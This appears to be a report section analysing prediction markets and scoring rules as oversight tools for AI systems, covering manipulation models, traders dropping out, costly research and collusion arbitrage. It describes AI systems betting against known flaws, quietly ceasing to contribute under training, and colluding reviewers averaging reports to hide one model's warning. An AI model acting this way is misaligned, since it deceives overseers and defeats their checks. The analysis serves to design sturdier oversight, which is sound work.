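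The manipulator's money may also go to traders who do nothing to improve the price. Lambert and colleagues consider a trader who knows nothing about the value but can see the noise traders' orders. This trader takes the other side of half of those orders, which costs the informed trader half the profit and leaves prices exactly as they were. If someone in the bug market could see the vendor's and noise traders' orders, only one test of the program would pay for itself instead of two. AI traders might well find it cheaper to study each other's habits than to check fifty thousand lines of code.

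Hanson and Oprea also assume that traders are risk-neutral, caring only about their average winnings. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *manipulating futures markets* (2004), called this unrealistic. A reply defended the assumption for small markets, where people trade amounts that are tiny compared with their wealth. The assumption matters because Kyle says that noise would no longer be harmless if the informed trader disliked risk. If the noise doubles to 200 but the informed trader is too nervous to order more than before, the total removes only a fifth of the uncertainty. Kyle, Ou-Yang and Wei, in *A Model of Portfolio Delegation and Strategic Trading*, let the informed side choose how much to find out. They also find that more noise makes prices more informative if the informed fund manager tolerates risk fairly well, and less informative otherwise.

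Small budgets have a similar effect. In the replication markets that Bossaerts and colleagues examined, traders had small budgets relative to b and moved prices only part of the way toward their beliefs. In a model by Siemroth, traders with larger endowments are more willing to pay for information, and giving everyone a larger endowment usually makes the price less biased. Large budgets may be the easiest condition for an operator to meet, since the operator can give any budget it likes to an AI system that trades for a training score, although the system's dishonest rivals would have the same budget.

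Lastly, somebody has to know roughly what manipulators want and how much their aims vary. If the vendor sells an average of 500 contracts while the market maker expects 300, the price will be 5 dollars too low on average. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, object that Hanson and Oprea assume this knowledge, so it is unsurprising that the average target cancels out. They add that the theorem concerns average accuracy and doesn't apply to market scoring rules. Under the logarithmic rule, the program moves the price by the same formula whoever is trading, so other traders have to correct for expected manipulation by trading with their own money. A newly trained model has no record of past behavior from which to estimate that correction.

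### When the manipulator is the one who knows

Suppose a group of AI systems wrote a program and want it to ship. They know how many bugs it has, and nobody else can find out at a reasonable cost. The systems may bet against what they know to be true. The prospect of profit can't attract better-informed opponents because there are none, and a large budget is little use to a trader who doesn't know which way to bet. The operator may still have a good idea of how strongly the systems push for approval. But if they push equally hard whatever they know, discounting their trades only returns the price to where it started. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism can't improve the price here, and the operator has to hope that the manipulators themselves will reveal something.

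*Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) studies a logarithmic market with two traders. Alice trades once, then Bob makes the final trade. Alice also gets a payment from outside the market that rises with the final price, and Bob knows this.

For example, let Alice have tested a program, so that she puts the chance that it is safe at 0.6 if the news is good and 0.4 if it is bad. Bob knows nothing except what he can infer from her trade, and b is 100. Convincing him that the news is good is worth 20 dollars to Alice. If her real belief is f, then reporting r loses her an average of

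b [f ln(f/r) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − r))].

If Alice has bad news, reporting 0.6 instead of 0.4 loses her about 8 dollars, which is worth it for a gain of 20, so Bob can't trust a report of 0.6. He can trust a report of 0.71, because with bad news it would lose her about 21 dollars, more than she would gain. With good news it loses her only about 3. Alice therefore reports 0.71 when the news is good and 0.4 when it is bad. After a report of 0.71, Bob moves the price back to 0.6 and earns the 3 dollars she gave up. The final price is right in both cases. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers take degrees that less able workers would not find worthwhile.

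They prove that such an equilibrium exists exactly when the highest report Alice would be willing to make with good news is at least as high as the highest she would make with bad news. This condition can fail if Alice gains more from passing off bad news as good than from proving that her news is good. Suppose Bob also has evidence, and the program ships whenever the final price is above one half. When Alice's news is good, Bob's usually is too, and the program would probably ship anyway. Proving that her news is good might then be worth only 2 dollars to her, too little to justify losing 3. When her news is bad, misleading Bob could still be worth 20 dollars, because her report could decide whether the program ships. With these payoffs, Bob can no longer learn from her report whether her news is good or bad.

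Even when the condition holds, other equilibria exist in which Alice reports the same number whatever she knows, so information is lost. Chen and colleagues think the equilibria in which she reveals her information are more natural, partly because they give the two traders the highest combined payoff when the outside payment rises faster and faster with the price.

The result also changes if Bob isn't sure that Alice has an outside stake. If she had none, she would have no reason to exaggerate and would report good news as 0.6. If she has a stake and bad news, she can now copy that report for 8 dollars. Chen and colleagues show that when the stake is large enough, no equilibrium reveals everything she knows. Hanson and Oprea find nearly the reverse, that uncertainty about the manipulator's aims improves the price. In their model that uncertainty makes it profitable for other people to investigate,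 whereas Bob has no way of checking what Alice knows. An operator whose AI systems hold information that nobody else can get would do better to find out and announce what each system stands to gain.

### Limiting the size of each trade

Huang and Shoham study a cruder manipulator, which knows nothing about the question, doesn't care about losing money and wants the final price as high as possible. If the honest trader knows who the manipulator is, they ignore its trade, so the manipulator can do harm only by trading last. If the honest trader merely suspects a manipulator, the manipulator imitates someone with good news, choosing at random among the more favorable kinds. Always claiming the best possible news can backfire, because the claim looks fake if such news is very rare. The manipulator does the most harm when the honest trader suspects nothing, because it can then claim the best possible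 news and be believed.

For this last case, they propose a limit on how far anyone can move the price in one turn. With a limit of 0.05, a trader who believes 0.58 can move the price from 0.50 only to 0.55 and must wait for another turn to move it further. A trader who moves the price by less than the limit has evidently reached the price they believe in, so the others can work out what that trader knows. When all the traders are honest and the limit is large enough, the price still ends up reflecting everyone's information. A manipulator who claims extreme news tends to keep pushing the price after the honest traders have stopped, so the operator can close the market once all but one trader have moved the price by less than the limit.

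Huang and Shoham tested the rule in simulations with two to four traders and limits from 0.01 to 0.5. In the best cases, closing early reduced the price's error to a tenth of what it would have been if trading had continued to the end. With small enough limits, the manipulator stopped last more than 80 percent of the time in most settings. The limits that produced the most accurate prices often needed fewer than ten rounds. Very small limits sometimes made matters worse, because the honest trader used the whole limit every turn and revealed nothing while the manipulator kept pushing the price.

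The rule worked less well when honest traders often had very good news, because they then looked like the manipulator. This is a serious drawback for oversight, where the most valuable participant may be the one model that has found a critical flaw and keeps trading after everyone else has stopped. The simulations also had only one manipulator, which always imitated the most extreme news. A manipulator that knew about the early closing would have reason to claim something more moderate. With two manipulators, waiting for all but one trader to stop would let at least one false claim through.

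## The case that honest participants will leave

The manipulators in Hanson and Oprea's model lose money but trade anyway because they want to influence the price. Honest participants have no such reason to keep trading. If they expect to lose to someone who knows more, they will stop, and the price won't reflect what they know. Economists have shown how careful traders can refuse to bet at all and how less careful ones drop out after losing.

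### An offer to bet is a warning

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, ask whether a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop should speculate on it. They prove that he will find nobody to trade with, provided that four conditions hold:

- No trader enjoys risk for its own sake.
- The starting allocation is efficient, meaning that before the private information arrived, no trade could have helped one person without hurting another. Everyone already has the insurance they want.
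- Traders agree on how to read evidence, such as how often an unsafe program fails a certain test. Starting from the same prior beliefs would guarantee this, but the theorem also allows traders to disagree about how likely the program was to be unsafe in the first place.
- When a trade happens, it is common knowledge that everyone finds it acceptable. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

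Under these conditions, private information can't lead to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading. If all the traders strictly dislike risk, they don't trade at all. This is because when nobody needs insurance, the only motive to trade is the hope of winning a bet, so someone's willingness to take the other side is evidence against taking yours. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

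Milgrom and Stokey show how this reasoning undoes a particular bet. Ana wins a dollar from Ben if the answer to some question is yes, and Ben wins a dollar from Ana if it is no. A clue numbered from 1 to 5 bears on the answer, but each of them sees it only roughly. Out of 100 cases, the clues and answers fall like this:

| Clue | Answer is yes | Answer is no | Ana sees | Ben sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
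| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is 3. Ana sees "3 or 4", where yes is right in 20 of 30 cases, so she likes betting on yes. Ben sees "2 or 3", where no is right in 20 of 30 cases, so he likes betting on no.

But Ben would refuse if he saw clue 1, because yes is then right four times in five. So when Ana sees "1 or 2", she should refuse, because Ben will accept only if the clue is 2, which favors him. Likewise, Ben should refuse when he sees "4 or 5", because Ana would refuse at 5 and clue 4 favors her. Now when Ana sees "3 or 4", she can infer from Ben's acceptance that the clue is 3, where the chances are even. She gains nothing on average by betting, so she will decline if she dislikes risk even slightly.

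If Ana skips this reasoning and bets whenever her own evidence favors yes, while Ben still does it, the bet goes ahead only on clues 2 and 3. Ana then wins 10 times and loses 20. Her evidence was sound and she acted on it honestly, but she ignored what she could have inferred from Ben's acceptance.

Real people do often bet against each other. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, suggests that they may be irrational, or may bet to show off their expertise, as people do in bars. He calls the dependence on such people the "irrational participation problem" and doubts that new markets could attract many more of them. Training AI systems to maximize their winnings should remove mistakes like Ana's, so the theorem may well describe AI systems better than it describes people.

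### How the less informed drop out

Most people on a real exchange have some reason to trade besides winning bets, such as needing cash or insuring against a loss. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) work out what better-informed traders cost these people. Kyle's market maker sees only the total of many orders, but Glosten and Milgrom's deals with one anonymous trader at a time and quotes a buying price and a selling price in advance. Competition keeps this market maker's average profit at zero.

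Take a contract that is worth a dollar or nothing, at even odds. Out of 100 traders who might arrive, 20 know which it is. The other 80 don't, and half of them want to buy and half to sell. If the contract is worth a dollar, 60 of the 100 would buy: the 20 informed traders and 40 of the rest. If it is worth nothing, only 40 would buy. The arrival of a buyer therefore raises the chance that the contract is worth a dollar to 60/(60 + 40), or 0.6, so the market maker has to charge 60 cents to break even. By the same argument, it can pay a seller only 40 cents. If a share m of traders are informed, the two prices are

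price to buy = (1 + m)/2

price to sell = (1 − m)/2.

The contract is worth 50 cents on average to an uninformed trader, who therefore loses m/2, or 10 cents here, on each trade. If everyone trades once, the 80 uninformed traders lose 8 dollars in total, and the 20 informed traders gain 40 cents each, also 8 dollars in total.

An uninformed trader will accept this cost if trading brings a private benefit of more than m/2. Those with smaller benefits leave. Informed traders then make up a larger share of those who remain, so m rises and trading becomes more expensive. Whether this stops depends on how much people need to trade. The table shows what happens to 80 uninformed traders whose private benefits are spread evenly from zero to a maximum of either 40 or 30 cents.

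| Round of departures | Uninformed left, maximum 40¢ | Cost per trade | Uninformed left, maximum 30¢ | Cost per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 10.0¢ | 80 | 10.0¢ |
| 1 | 60 | 12.5¢ | 53 | 13.6¢ |
| 3 | 53 | 13.6¢ | 38 | 17.2¢ |
| 6 | 52 | 13.8¢ | 27 | 21.1¢ |
| 10 | 52 | 13.8¢ | 0 | market closed |

With a maximum of 40 cents, about a third of the uninformed traders leave, and with a maximum of 30 cents, they all do. The market maker must then charge a full dollar for the asset and pay nothing for it, so even the informed traders can't make a profit. Glosten and Milgrom compare this breakdown to George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers' fear of bad cars drives good cars off the market.

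An AI system that trades only for a score has no private benefit from trading, so it would leave this market as soon as m rose above zero, unless it was informed itself.

A closed market also stays closed until the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way, because there are no trades to bring that information into the price.

But if trading continues, more insiders also make the price accurate sooner. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, doubling the insiders from 10 to 20 percent of traders roughly doubles the gap between the buying and selling prices but cuts the time needed to absorb the information to about a quarter. The gap then shrinks, so uninformed traders who can wait can trade cheaply. The simulations in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) are also evidence against a collapse. Market makers, who quote the prices, tended to profit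 more as the market became better informed, and better-informed traders cost them most when the price was far from the true value. This doesn't show that uninformed traders did any better.

Real markets can also keep running when a few traders know much more than the rest. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute most of the movement toward accurate prices on Polymarket to 3.14 percent of its accounts.

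### Who pays for finding things out

The informed traders discussed so far got their information for free. If they have to pay for it, an accurate price can drive them out too. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) considers traders who can either pay to research an asset or save the money and look at the price.

Without noise, the price reveals everything the researchers have learned, so none of them can earn back the cost of research. But if they all stop paying for it, the price reveals nothing, and someone can profit by paying again, provided the research isn't too expensive. No number of researchers is therefore stable, and Grossman and Stiglitz show that trade falls toward zero as the noise does.

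Noise solves this by hiding part of what the researchers know. Traders pay for research until doing so is no better than watching the price, and at that point, Grossman and Stiglitz's equations imply that the price reflects this share of what research can reveal:

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

Here c is the cost of research, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the ratio of the uncertainty about the asset that research can remove to the uncertainty it can't. If ac is 0.1 and n is 1, the price reflects 78 percent of what could be known. Halving the cost raises this to 89 percent, and only free research would bring it to 100. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula because more noise leads more traders to do research, which cancels the noise's effect on the price's accuracy.

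An unsubsidized market among identical copies of one model would therefore be nearly useless to an operator. The copies would have few disagreements to trade on, and each would do best to leave the analysis to the others.

### An operator who is willing to lose

Glosten and Milgrom blame part of the harm on the rule that the market maker must break even on every trade. They say everyone could be better off if the market maker took losses on some trades and made them up on others. In Hanson's market scoring rule, the operator doesn't need to make up the losses.

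This removes the main step in the no-trade argument. Ben's acceptance was a warning to Ana because he would accept only when the trade suited him. Hanson's market maker accepts every trade, so a trader learns nothing from its acceptance. It also charges no spread to protect itself. A better-informed trader who arrives later can't reduce an earlier trader's profit, because that profit depends only on the price the earlier trader found, the price they left and the outcome.

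Hanson's requirement for taking part is that, if passing earns zero, an honest report must earn zero or more on average, by the participant's own beliefs. A market scoring rule meets this requirement, and a participant with even a little new information expects to gain.

The rule also partly answers Grossman and Stiglitz. A researcher profits from the trade that first brings the information into the price, so it doesn't matter that everyone can read the price afterward. A second researcher who has paid for the same information earns nothing, but the operator doesn't need to buy it twice.

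Someone still has to want the answer enough to pay for it. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* argues that markets on a wide range of important questions won't work without subsidies, and that the expense usually makes other ways of gathering information more attractive. In Tetlock and Hahn's model (*Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, 2007), a decision maker who needs information does subsidize the market, but by less than would be best for society. Subsidizing is easier for an AI developer during training, because the payments are points in a score and cost nothing to hand out. But the developer still has to pay for computing time, which creates the next difficulty.

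### When the reward is too small to cover the thinking

With b at 100 and a price of 0.5, a participant who believes 0.6 expects to gain about 2 dollars by reporting that belief, while one who believes 0.51 expects to gain about 2 cents. The gap between belief and price is a tenth as large in the second case, but the expected gain is a hundredth as large. Participants with a little new information therefore gain on average, but not by much.

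*lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for how much a trader can expect to earn from a piece of evidence. The amount is the subsidy parameter b times the evidence's mutual information with the answer, which is the average amount by which the evidence reduces uncertainty. At b = 100 and even odds, a test that is right 60 percent of the time is worth 2 dollars, one that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 19, and one that is always right is worth 69. If the 60 percent test costs 5 dollars in computing time, an AI system that optimizes for its net score won't run it. The operator can make the test worthwhile by raising b to at least 250.

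The reward for checking also falls as the price approaches certainty. If the price already implies a 98 percent chance that a program is safe, a test that settles the question is worth at most $9.80 at b = 100. At 99.9 percent, it is worth 79 cents. So for rare but disastrous flaws, the price can stay at "almost certainly safe" because nobody finds it worthwhile to check. An operator who worries about such flaws has to raise b for those questions.

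*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) shows that a price can get stuck even when the traders could settle the question by pooling what they already know. The paper models a market scoring rule in which each trader may pay for extra evidence before trading.

The example applies to a program that is unsafe only if a customer uses one particular setting. One AI system knows which setting is dangerous, and another knows which setting the customer uses. Customers mostly avoid the dangerous setting, so each system, knowing only its own half, puts the chance of safety at 98 percent. The market price is already 98 percent, so neither system has a reason to move it, and neither learns what the other knows. If a conclusive test costs 10 dollars and b is 100, nobody runs the test.

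Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that making research cheaper doesn't always solve this problem. If the answer to a question is yes in at least two possible situations and no in at least two others, then for some starting beliefs and some divisions of the information, the price can stick however low the cost, as long as it isn't zero. A contract that pays a different amount in every possible situation avoids the problem once research is cheap enough. This is a reason to ask about more than whether the program is safe, since finer payoffs give traders more ways to show what they know.

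Buying evidence can also benefit other traders more than the buyer. In another of their examples, a contract can pay 0, 1, 2 or 3, and its true value is 0. One trader buys a noisy signal and moves the price from 1.5 to 1.2. A second trader works out the true value from that change and moves the price to 0. If the rule pays each trader for the reduction in squared error, the first earns 0.81 minus the cost of the signal, and the second, who didn't buy it, earns 1.44.

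### A weaker AI that trades after a stronger one

Oversight schemes will often bring together models of different ability, such as an older model that the operator trusts and a newer one that knows more. Suppose both models are honest, a program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and b is 100. The stronger model's evidence points to the right answer 80 percent of the time, and the weaker model's 60 percent. The stronger model trades first and moves the price to 0.8 or 0.2.

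How the weaker AI should respond to the price depends on where its evidence came from. If it ran an independent test, it should combine the result with the price. For example, if the price is 0.8, a favorable result justifies moving it to 0.86, and an unfavorable one justifies moving it to 0.73. But if the weaker AI only saw a noisier version of the stronger AI's evidence, the price already reflects that evidence, and moving the price would count it twice.

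| What the weaker AI does | Its average profit |
|---|---|
| Trades before the stronger AI | +$2.01 |
| Trades second and adds evidence that is new | +$1.29 |
| Trades second and adds evidence already in the price | −$1.28 |
| Trades second and replaces the price with its own estimate | −$17.26 |
| Passes | $0 |

The gain from adding new evidence almost exactly equals the loss from adding old evidence. An AI that thinks its evidence is equally likely to be new or old will therefore gain almost nothing on average if it trades as though the evidence were new. Moving the price about half as far earns an average of 33 cents, so the AI does better to pass if computing costs it a dollar.

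The weaker AI can pass without harm if the price already includes its evidence. Otherwise, the operator loses an independent check on the stronger model, which may have been the reason for including the weaker one. *The Viability of Blockchain Markets under Discrete Clearing and Paid Priority* (2026) describes a similar loss in a market where traders bid for a place in the queue. Traders below a certain cutoff stay out, and the price becomes less accurate without their information.

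The $17.26 loss shows that honesty can mean two different things here. One is reporting what the model's own test suggests, as a witness would, and a model that does this loses heavily to a better-informed rival. The other is reporting what the model should believe after seeing the price, which is what the scoring rule rewards. For a weaker model, that belief is usually close to the price. An operator who wants independent testimony from every model shouldn't pay for it with a market scoring rule that shows the models the current price.

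Letting the weaker AI trade first is a cheap remedy. It then earns about 2 dollars on average. If the stronger AI already has all the weaker one's information, it earns 2 dollars less, so the operator's total payment doesn't change. However, the operator needs to know which model is weaker on the question. Publishing the traders' reasons alongside the price would also help, because a model could then check whether another trader had already used its evidence.

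### What it means for an AI system to stay in

Like a person, an AI system that chooses whether to trade takes part if its expected reward, minus the cost of computing, is higher than the reward for passing.

A model in training usually doesn't choose whether to participate. The operator enters it in the market, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Training can therefore remove its honest behavior. If adding its own evidence loses $1.28 on average and passing loses nothing, the model will learn to pass. It will learn to copy the price if copying earns as much as investigating and uses less computing time, or to bluff if bluffing earns the most. The operator still sees the same number of participants and may not notice that one of them has stopped contributing.

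Even behavior that is profitable on average can be hard to learn. A model that is right to move the price from 0.50 to 0.51 gains $1.98 or loses $2.02 each time, for an average gain of 2 cents. After 10,000 independent questions, luck would still typically shift its average by 2 cents in either direction. A move from 0.50 to 0.60 gains about $2 on average, and the typical shift from luck falls to that size after only about 100 questions. Training will therefore reinforce large contributions long before small ones, and it may never reliably reward the small ones.

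The standard is higher still if the operator trains several models and keeps only the best. A weaker model that earns $1.29 per question does better than passing, but it will lose its place to a stronger one that earns $19. To keep the weaker model as a check, the operator would have to judge it by what it adds to the price rather than by its rank.

A flat fee for attendance doesn't solve the problem either. A fee can persuade a person to show up, but adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change which behavior scores highest for a trained model. A bonus only for moving the price would change that, but it would also reward models for moving the price when they have no relevant information. Overseers can test whether a quiet model has stopped contributing by including some questions on which only that model has the relevant evidence and seeing whether it still trades.

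## The case that colluding participants defeat the payments

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who acts alone maximizes their expected payment by reporting honestly. Forecasters who can share information and split their winnings may earn more by misreporting, and sometimes the extra payment is guaranteed.

### How three forecasters gain by agreeing

Suppose an operator asks three experts for the chance of rain and pays each of them separately. An expert who gave probability p to what actually happened receives, in dollars,

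S(p) = 1 − (1 − p)².

This is the quadratic rule at half its earlier scale with 50 cents added, so an honest report still has the highest average payment. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three experts believe the chance is 40, 50 and 90 percent. They meet beforehand and agree to all report 60 percent, the average of their beliefs.

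| Reports | Total pay if it rains | Total pay if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 40%, 50%, 90% | $2.38 | $1.78 |
| Agreed: 60%, 60%, 60% | $2.52 | $1.92 |

The group gains 14 cents whether or not it rains. If it rains, the expert who believed 90 percent earns 15 cents less than with an honest report, but the others can make up the difference. All three can agree that each will end up with what an honest report would have earned, plus a third of the 14 cents. Any shared report between about 54.6 and 63.7 percent, not just 60, leaves the group better off in both cases.

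Under this rule, the gain from reporting the average is the sum of the squared distances between the beliefs and their average, here 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14. Tripling every distance therefore multiplies the gain by nine, and experts who already agree gain nothing.

In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2011) proved that whenever members of a coalition disagree about a yes-or-no question, they can raise their total pay, whatever the outcome, by all reporting a suitably chosen number. They call this arbitrage. The result holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which an honest report earns more on average than any other report.

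The proof uses the difference between what a report pays if it rains and what it pays if it stays dry. This difference increases with the reported chance of rain, so some report q, between the lowest and highest beliefs, has a difference equal to the average for the honest reports. If everyone switches to q, the group's total pay changes by the same amount whether or not it rains. That change must be a gain, because someone who believed q would expect q to pay more than any other report.

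Under the logarithmic rule with b at 100, the same three experts would all report about 64.5 percent and gain about 40 dollars.

Forecasters can take part in a coalition without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects weather forecasts and pays each forecaster what the operator would have paid. The portal submits the same blended forecast on everyone's behalf and keeps the difference, a guaranteed profit that requires no knowledge of the weather. A service that passes an operator's questions to several AI models could do the same.

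### What the operator loses

The operator also stops seeing disagreement, which is usually a bigger loss than the extra 14 cents. Suppose three AI reviewers estimate the chance that a program is safe. Two believe 99 percent, and the third, which has noticed something odd, believes 5 percent. If they reported honestly, the operator would investigate what the third reviewer saw. If they collude, all three report 68 percent, which looks like mild, shared doubt. They gain 59 cents, four times as much as the rain forecasters, because their true estimates differ much more.

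Neyman and Roughgarden point out that collusion also stops an operator from giving more weight to the experts it trusts more, and from learning over time which experts are accurate. They add that the operator can't infer the experts' beliefs from their reports, because so many different misreports are profitable. Chun and Shachter found one harmless case, in which an operator using the quadratic rule wants only the average of the forecasts and still gets it.

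Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, note that forecasting projects often have people discuss a question in small groups before they answer. Discussion gives people the chance to collude, but it can also make forecasts more accurate, so preventing contact between forecasters could reduce accuracy.

### Payments that add up to zero

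With only two experts, the operator can pay each their own score minus the other's. Neither expert controls the amount subtracted, so honesty is still best for each. The two payments always add up to zero, so no joint misreport can raise the total.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) applies this idea to AI oversight. One AI agent picks the details that a decision maker will see, and a second may add more. The first agent earns more for picking fewer details, but loses heavily if the second agent's additions change the decision. The researchers make the two scores add up to zero to prevent collusion. They have applied the method to language models that choose a few software tests so that a weaker judge can tell which of two pieces of code is better.

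Payments that sum to zero remove the reward for colluding but don't add a penalty. Suppose two reviewers are paid by the difference in their scores, and both believe a program has a 20 percent chance of being safe. If both say 90 percent, each receives nothing, just as if both had been honest. The only thing that keeps them honest is that either one could break the agreement, report 20 percent, and expect to take 49 cents from the other. If they can rely on each other, even a tiny outside benefit from a favorable verdict makes lying worthwhile.

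With more than two experts, some can collude against the rest. Under a rule proposed by Kilgour and Gerchak, each expert receives their own score minus the group's average score, so the payments again add up to zero. Chun and Shachter show that a coalition of c experts out of m still keeps a fraction 1 − c/m of the gain from averaging. If the three rain forecasters belong to a group of six, they keep half of the 14 cents, and the three outsiders each pay a little over 2 cents to cover it. With many similar forecasters, a coalition gains the most when it includes half of them.

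This rule protects the operator's budget, but honest outsiders lose money to colluders who may know no more than they do. Chun and Shachter warn that these losses weaken the outsiders' incentive to take part, much as better-informed traders drive out uninformed ones in Glosten and Milgrom's market model.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a very similar payment, which gives each AI predictor its own score minus the average score of the others. The payment's main purpose is to stop a predictor from steering a decision maker toward the action with the most predictable result. Hudson's proofs assume that all the predictors hold the same correct belief, so they have no differences to average away. Models with different information would not meet this assumption.

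### Rules for larger groups

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues came close to finding one. Let n experts report probabilities of "yes" that add up to T, let pᵢ be expert i's report, and let x be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Expert i receives

(T − n/2)ᵏ + k(x − pᵢ)(T − n/2)ᵏ⁻¹,

where k is an even number that the operator chooses. A coalition's total pay then depends on its members' reports only through their sum. Raising the sum increases the coalition's pay if the answer is yes and reduces it if the answer is no, so no misreport can bring a gain in both cases.

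The proof requires every report to stay between a small number ε and 1 − ε, and k to exceed (n + 2)/(2ε), where n is the number of experts. With five experts and reports limited to between 10 and 90 percent, k must be more than 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could then reach about 10¹³ dollars. Dividing all the payments by a constant makes them affordable but nearly removes the incentive in ordinary cases. If the largest payment is a million dollars and the five reports average 60 percent, the outcome changes each expert's pay by less than a trillionth of a cent.

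Freeman and colleagues also propose simpler rules with weaker incentives. One pays a dollar to anyone whose report was on the right side of 50 percent. Members of a coalition can't guarantee themselves a gain by changing sides, but an expert who believes 51 percent has no reason to report 51 rather than 99. Another rule pays everyone the score of the median report. Coalition members then gain nothing by averaging their reports, but the best and worst forecasters are paid the same, and most reports don't affect anyone's pay. A third rule adds a small amount of the median payment to the one-dollar rule. This makes an honest report the only one an expert is sure not to regret, and they consider the rule practical. It would still be a weak training signal for an AI system, because small improvements in the system's forecasts would rarely change its score.

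Neyman and Roughgarden then found a strictly proper rule that prevents arbitrage for any number of experts without limiting their reports. For a yes-or-no question with m experts, let pᵢ be the probability that expert i gave to the actual outcome, and p̄ the average that the others gave it. At the scale used here, expert i receives

(m − 1)²(1 − p̄)² − (1 − pᵢ)² + a p̄,

where a is a fixed number that is either negative or at least 2(m − 1)². Experts always lose money for their own errors. If a is negative, they gain from everyone else's errors, and if a is positive, they lose from those too.

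The proof has two steps. Let uᵢ = 1 − pᵢ be the probability that expert i gave to the wrong answer, and let U be the total of these errors over all the experts. The others' errors then add up to U − uᵢ, so the first two terms of the payment become

(U − uᵢ)² − uᵢ² = U(U − 2uᵢ).

The sum of these over a coalition depends only on the sum of its members' errors, and so does the last term. The group therefore earns the same whether its three members report 40, 50 and 90 percent or all report 60 percent.

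The second step deals with misreports that do change the sum. If a is negative, the coalition's pay always rises with its total error. But moving probability from rain to dry weather increases the error if it rains and reduces it if it stays dry. Such a misreport gains in one case and loses in the other, so it isn't arbitrage. (The last term is needed because without it, two colluders could sometimes gain in one case and lose nothing in the other, if everyone else was certain of the answer.)

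This rule blocks guaranteed gains, but coalitions can still raise their expected pay. Suppose *a* is just below zero and three experts are all certain that it will rain. If they say so, each expects to receive almost nothing. If they all say that it will certainly stay dry, each expects 3 dollars. The lie would earn them 3 dollars less than the truth if it stayed dry, but they are sure it will rain.

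A large positive a rules out this example, but experts can still expect to gain by colluding. If three experts each think there is a 50% chance of rain, honest reports earn them 75 cents each, plus a/2. If they all claim to be certain of rain, each expects $1.50, plus a/2. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) says that a rule admits expected arbitrage when a coalition can misreport so that no member expects the group's total to fall and at least one expects it to rise. He proves that the members can then share the money so that none expects to lose and at least one expects to gain. He leaves open whether any strictly proper rule prevents expected arbitrage. AI systems trained to maximize their average score would not need a guaranteed profit, so expected arbitrage is the more relevant standard for oversight.

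### Scoring against a random partner

In the preprint *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, Edwards (2024) claims to answer Neyman's question by pairing experts at random after they report and paying each one their own score minus their partner's. An expert acting alone does best by reporting honestly, and each pair's payments add up to zero.

Edwards's proof covers only the case where two colluding experts are paired with each other. In a larger group, colluders will often be paired with outsiders. The short derivation for that case is this report's own and is not a published result.

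Let c of the m experts collude, with m even so that everyone has a partner. Each colluder is equally likely to be paired with any of the other m − 1 experts, so on average the rule subtracts

(the sum of the other experts' scores) / (m − 1).

Add up the colluders' payments. Each colluder's score counts once in full, and the rule subtracts it c − 1 times, once for each fellow colluder, divided by m − 1. What remains is 1 − (c − 1)/(m − 1), so the coalition's expected total is

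((m − c)/(m − 1)) × (the sum of the colluders' scores) − (a term that depends only on the outsiders).

The colluders can't change the last term. As long as at least one expert is outside the coalition, the colluders still earn more from the first term by raising the sum of their quadratic scores, which they can do by averaging their reports.

This agrees with Chun and Shachter's theorem. On average, random pairing pays each expert m/(m − 1) times what Kilgour and Gerchak's rule pays. The coalition's share under that rule is 1 − c/m, and multiplying it by m/(m − 1) gives (m − c)/(m − 1). Hudson's rule for AI predictors pays the same on average as random pairing.

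If one outsider joins the three rain forecasters, one of the three is paired with the outsider, and the payments between the other two cancel. The table shows how much the coalition gains or loses by having all its members say 60 percent.

| Colluder paired with the outsider | Change if it rains | Change if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| The one who believes 40% | +$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| The one who believes 50% | +$0.09 | −$0.11 |
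| The one who believes 90% | −$0.15 | +$0.45 |
| Average of the three | +$0.047 | +$0.047 |

Pairing removes the certain profit, because the coalition can lose on a particular draw. But the coalition's average gain is positive whether or not it rains, so every member expects the group to profit, which is expected arbitrage by Neyman's definition. An unlucky draw would matter little to AI systems that answer thousands of questions.

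Edwards's second design puts the experts in a random circle and subtracts the previous expert's score from each expert's pay. Edwards argues that colluders must sit next to each other, because each report affects only its author's pay and the next person's. But colluders scattered among outsiders can still average their reports and share the money. Because each expert is equally likely to follow any of the others, the colluders' expected total pay is the same as under random pairing, so neither design settles Neyman's question.

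### When every payment passes through one price

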